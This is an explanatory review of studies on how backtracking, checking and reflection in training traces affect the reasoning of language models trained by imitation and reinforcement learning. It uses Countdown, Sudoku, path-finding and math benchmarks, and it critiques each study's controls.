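In the number game Countdown, players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as $(30-25+3)\times 4$. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two 3-billion-parameter base models on this game with the same reinforcement learning. Both started with very low scores, but Qwen2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%.

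The researchers suspected that Qwen already had useful habits, so they had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviors in the models' working: checking a result, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Qwen did all four more often than Llama before training, and during training its accuracy rose as it checked and backtracked more. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that appears in successful attempts, so a model that almost never backtracks has little chance of learning to.

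Two models can differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues then changed the behaviors directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,000 Countdown problems in ways that showed particular behaviors, and trained the models on these solutions before the same reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better. When the solutions showed all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking, while the other two faded.

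Llama did just as well when trained on examples that all ended in wrong answers, as long as the working showed the right habits. The examples contained no correct solutions to copy, so they must have helped by showing a way of working.

Writing more text wasn't enough. Llama stayed at 30% to 35% when the training examples had no reasoning, or had placeholder tokens matching the length of real reasoning. But these controls also lacked Countdown arithmetic, and every set of examples with real reasoning included backtracking. The experiment has no comparison with reasoning that never backtracks, so some of the gain could have come from practice at the game.

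In a further test that deals with this better, the researchers used mathematical web pages to make two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four behaviors and one with almost none. Another model rewrote both sets in the same format. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the Llama model trained on the rich set matched Qwen, while the one trained on the other set improved little. This is fairly good evidence that the behaviors matter, although it doesn't separate the effect of returns from that of the other three.

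Countdown also suits trial and error especially well, because a wrong attempt is obvious as soon as the total misses the target. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments like "which is too high" and just tried one combination after another. A count of written checks would then have fallen, although the model was still searching.

### Why perfect solutions don't teach a model to go back

Textbook solutions usually leave out the author's failed attempts. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove that a model trained to imitate such solutions can be extremely slow to recover from a wrong turn. (RLVR is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training to imitate examples.)

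The proof uses a path-finding task. A start point leads to a fork with $W$ branches. Each branch is a chain of $K$ "diamonds", pairs of points joined by $L$ parallel edges, and ends in a dead end. One of the dead ends is the target. The model chooses its next move using only the edge it has just crossed and its direction. It can't tell which branch is right, so it has to try them. Before the training, it takes every available move with equal probability.

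The imitation examples are shortest paths, which only go forward, so the model learns to keep going forward when it is already doing so. Its choices on the way back don't change, because no example includes a backward move.

Suppose this model reaches the wrong dead end. To get out, it has to cross each diamond from the far side to the near side and then continue toward the fork:

1. At the far side, $L$ edges lead back and one leads forward, so it continues back with probability $L/(L+1)$.
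2. At the near side, one edge leads back and $L$ lead forward, so it continues back with probability $1/(L+1)$.

If it turns around at any point, its training takes it straight to the dead end again. The chance of getting out in one attempt is therefore

$$\left(\frac{L}{(L+1)^2}\right)^K$$

With five parallel edges and three diamonds, that's about 1 in 373. With fifteen diamonds, it's about 1 in 7 trillion.

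Reinforcement learning solves the problem because the model trains on its own attempts, which do run into dead ends. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for every move. Turning around again while backing out of a dead end makes the path longer, so training makes it less likely. Wei and Kim prove that the model eventually learns to keep going back once it has started. The expected time to find the target then grows in proportion to $WK$, compared with $WL^K$ for the model that imitated shortest paths. In a simulation with fifteen branches of fifteen diamonds, the trained model needed about 900 moves.

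This proof depends mainly on the penalty for length. Even a model that wanders at random will reach the target eventually, so every attempt earns the same reward for success and only the length differs. DeepSeek, by contrast, rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers in the right format. Wei and Kim expect a limit on length to have much the same effect as a penalty, which would bring the theory closer to DeepSeek's kind of training.

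Imitation also works if the examples come from the model trained by reinforcement learning. Those traces include wrong branches and efficient ways out of them, and a student trained on them also needs time proportional to $WK$. So the advantage of reinforcement learning in the paper's title is only over imitation of perfect solutions. Distilled models normally learn from traces with many returns.

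The theory agrees with what Gandhi and colleagues found, since the untrained model in the path-finding task already returns to earlier steps sometimes by chance, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that behavior. But a dead end in this task is unmistakable. In the round-table problem, R1 detected that 240 and 720 couldn't both be right and still didn't find the missing cases. The proof covers returning from an obvious failure, which may be the easier part of the problem in mathematics.

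### How many returns should the examples contain?

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of returns directly. A program solved puzzles and wrote out each solution with a fixed number of detours. In each detour, the solution takes a wrong branch, returns to the last valid decision and continues correctly. In a Countdown example with one return, the third step subtracts the wrong number from 200 and gets 153. After the word "Wait", the solution goes back to the second step and subtracts 76 to reach the target of 124.

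Three small models studied these examples as a warm-up and then went through reinforcement learning on the same kind of puzzle. Besides Countdown, the puzzles were Sudoku and Arc-1D, where the model has to work out the rule that changes one row of colored cells into another. These were the final accuracies:

| Puzzle | Returns per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
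| Arc-1D | 0 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 91.5% |
| Arc-1D | 1 | 86.9% | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| Arc-1D | 2 | 86.1% | 89.3% | 87.2% |
| Arc-1D | 3 | 84.8% | 91.4% | 82.6% |
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |
| Countdown | 1 | 69.7% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| Countdown | 2 | 60.8% | 57.7% | 48.2% |
| Countdown | 3 | 32.4% | 31.4% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Sudoku | 1 | 0.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
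| Sudoku | 5 | 28.9% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| Sudoku | 10 | 0.0% | 28.0% | 26.9% |

Training on traces with one return worked best for Countdown in all three models, and training on traces with no returns worked best for Arc-1D. The Countdown result also held for the newer Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 47.6% with one return and 35.2% with none.

Five returns worked best for Sudoku in both Qwen models, but this result is less certain. The 3B Qwen model scored zero with both one and ten returns, while the other two models did reasonably well with either number. That looks more like collapsed training runs than a real effect of the number of returns. Llama did best with ten, but by only 1.7 points. The safer conclusion is that some backtracking in the examples helped with Sudoku, though the best amount is uncertain.

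Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking. They treat Arc-1D as the easiest of the three tasks because the untrained 3B model solved 1.8% of its puzzles, compared with 0.4% for Countdown and none for Sudoku. But after reinforcement learning without any warm-up, the same model solved 47.9% of Countdown puzzles and only 23.4% of Arc-1D puzzles. QwQ-32B also did worse on Arc-1D. So difficulty may not explain why backtracking helps more on some tasks than others. Countdown and Sudoku both require searching through many combinations, whereas the Arc-1D examples draw on a small pool of rules, so backtracking may be less useful there.

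That 47.9% is also higher than the 38.9% the 3B model scored after a warm-up with no returns. Warming up on perfect examples seems to have been worse than using no examples, roughly as Wei and Kim's theory would predict. But the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

After the warm-up, the model also makes a different number of returns than its training examples contain. For Countdown, the paper lists an average output of 109 tokens with the no-return data and 796 with the one-return data, but the printed example with one return is under 200 tokens long. If the 796 tokens describe what the trained model wrote, it had probably learned to return many times from examples with only one return. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of returns from that of length, since the one-return version had about seven times as much text to work with.

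Wrong examples were useful here too. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models on attempts by the models' own earlier versions, and on most tasks wrong attempts led to changes similar to those from correct ones. But when the researchers shuffled the examples so that each problem was paired with another problem's solution, reinforcement learning hardly worked. The working evidently has to address the given problem, not just have the form of backtracking.

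Most of this evidence comes from puzzles. In a small test on MATH, a model with half a billion parameters scored 25.7% after training on solutions with one return and 20.8% after training on the originals. A much stronger model wrote the versions with a return by adding a mistake and its correction to the original solution, so its rewriting could have helped in other ways. *LogicTrack* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B also did better on logic problems after training on traces with backtracking than after training on data without it.

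### Better first answers from more reflection

Kang and colleagues tested whether reflection in training traces helps models solve competition-style mathematics problems. They selected traces by R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended with the correct answer and stated it more than six times. They made six training sets of 28 million tokens each by cutting the traces after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. The original model then wrote a final response from each cut.

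The student models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When trained on traces from Qwen3-8B, they scored 4.05 points higher on average if the traces were cut after the sixth answer rather than the first. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and 0.3 from later correction.

The students also copied the habit of reflecting, writing 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace for that gain of 0.3 points. The small gain is consistent with how rarely reflection corrected an answer in the finished reasoning models. The number of tokens before the first answer barely changed, so the students weren't getting better first answers by working longer on them.

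Kang and colleagues suggest that the student learns more mathematics from the longer traces because they show several ways to solve the same problem. That is plausible, but the sets differ in more than reflection. To keep the number of tokens equal, the researchers used 6,754 problems for the shortest traces and 3,405 for the longest, so the average training example was about 4,100 tokens long in the first set and 8,200 in the second.

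Having fewer problems should normally be a disadvantage, so it probably doesn't explain why the longer traces worked better, but length or repetition might. A student may benefit from practice with long texts whatever they contain, or from seeing the same solution several times, much as it would from repeating a smaller set of problems. A good control would give the student several separate solutions to each problem, each ending at its first answer, with the same total length as the longer traces. If that worked equally well, the returns wouldn't be necessary.

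Another experiment tested whether students could learn to correct themselves. For about 6,000 problems, the researchers had one trace that corrected a wrong answer and another that only confirmed a right one. They made five training sets, varying the share of problems that used the corrective trace from 0% to 100%. Accuracy stayed between 25.6% and 27.3% for Llama and between 43.1% and 44.8% for Qwen, with no trend in either. After a wrong answer, Llama's next answer was correct 5.3% of the time if all its training traces were corrective and 5.0% if none were. For Qwen, the rates were 3.6% and 4.1%.

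The training traces may have contained few corrections, because a trace needed only one to qualify and could also contain many confirmations. A student model that imitates such a trace also learns to write the wrong answer that comes before the correction. Still, there is no evidence here that training on corrections teaches a model to correct its own mistakes.

Reinforcement learning also improved first answers much more than it increased the gain from reflection. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. For the 7B model, first answers improved by 7.7 points and the gain from reflection grew by 0.1. For the 32B model, first answers improved by 4.6 points and the gain from reflection grew by 0.3. If the models learned to catch more of their mistakes, they caught them before reaching a first answer, which this method can't detect.

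### Removing the middle of the traces

More returns in the training data aren't always better, even for first answers. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, removed the middle of each training trace, where they often saw repeated checks and backtracking. They kept the beginning and the end, and cut about 20% of the tokens overall. The students did slightly better without the missing part, averaged over AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond:

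| Student | Complete traces | Middle removed | End removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73.5% | 75.2% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 65.8% | 67.5% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.0% | 60.0% | 58.2% |

The gains are small. Much of the 32B model's gain came from AIME 2024, where 4.4 points equals about 1.3 of the 30 problems. But the student models trained on less text and clearly didn't need what was missing.

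This is compatible with the findings of Kang and colleagues, who shortened traces from the end. In this study, removing the end also lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 3.6 points, but it made almost no difference to the 32B model. Some of those cuts could have removed part of the solution as well as the reflection after it.

Cutting the middle of a trace doesn't isolate the effect of returns, because it removes other steps too. Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting only the steps that shared many words with one of the five steps before them, which comes closer to removing repetition. In tests on a smaller training set, the 32B model's score rose by 0.4 points and the 8B model's fell by 4.0. The researchers think this filter sometimes deleted important early steps, such as definitions, because their wording overlapped heavily with nearby steps.

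They tried something similar in reinforcement learning. When the training ignored the middle fifth of each attempt, Qwen3-1.7B's average score rose from 51.2% to 52.4%. So a model can improve without getting credit for everything it wrote, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that middle fifth was returns.

### Does training add returns or remove them?

*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by imitation, reinforcement learning or both. The study collected 256 attempts at each problem from each model and built graphs much as *Topology of Reasoning* did, but grouped sentences into 2,000 clusters by meaning.

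Both kinds of training increased the share of small cyclic patterns, which are groups of four nodes that include a closed ring of links. Matsutani and colleagues interpret this as a sign of backtracking and checking. However, each graph combines all 256 attempts, so it can contain a ring even if no attempt went back. For example, a ring forms if one attempt goes from A to B to C and another goes directly from A to C. The result therefore doesn't show that either kind of training adds returns.

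The graphs do show a difference in variety. Reinforcement learning concentrated the visits on a small number of steps, while imitation spread them over many more. Whole attempts changed in a similar way. For the 1.5B models on AIME 2024, the researchers grouped similar attempts at each problem and counted the groups:

| Training | Distinct correct attempts | Distinct wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
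| None (base model) | 4.4 | 88.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 |
| Imitation | 22.2 | 82.2 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 |

Accuracy explains some of this, since a model that fails less often has fewer wrong attempts to group. The models also learned from different data. But the large increase in distinct correct attempts after imitation fits Kang and colleagues' suggestion that students learn a variety of methods from long traces.

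Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, counted returns within single traces. They started from the 7B distilled version of R1 and trained it on physics problems in two ways. One version learned by reinforcement, and the other imitated traces from a larger Qwen3 model. Each version then made 100 attempts at each of 80 problems. The researchers searched the traces for 13 kinds of phrase that signal a correction, such as "Wait, no" and "Let me recalculate", and left out vaguer words like "Hmm". The table shows the average number per trace:

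| Attempts | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| Correct | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Wrong | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |

Reinforcement learning hardly changed the total number of returns. Imitation reduced it by 40%, although the traces became 17% longer. Both versions were more accurate than the original, which scored 39% on these problems. The reinforcement-learning version scored about 54%, and the imitation version, which went back least, scored about 58%. On physics problems from other sources, the reinforcement-learning version outperformed the imitation version.

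The reduction after imitation may partly be a change in wording. A student that copies a different teacher may also copy how that teacher announces corrections, and the 13 phrases could miss some of those corrections.

Woodward and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning moved backtracking toward problems that the model could solve. The trained model probably did go back more often in attempts that succeeded. It also solved more problems, and the newly solved ones were probably harder, so its correct attempts would include more returns even if its behavior on each problem hadn't changed. But for this to explain the whole increase, the newly correct attempts would have to average about 41 returns each. The original model's wrong attempts averaged only 31.4, and training would probably fix the ones closest to success first.

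These results depend on the model's starting point. The 7B model had already learned to go back by imitating R1, so reinforcement learning didn't have to create the habit, though it may have done so in R1-Zero. The effect of imitation also depends on the teacher, whose traces can lead a model that seldom goes back to do so more often or, as with the physics problems, lead one that often goes back to do so less.
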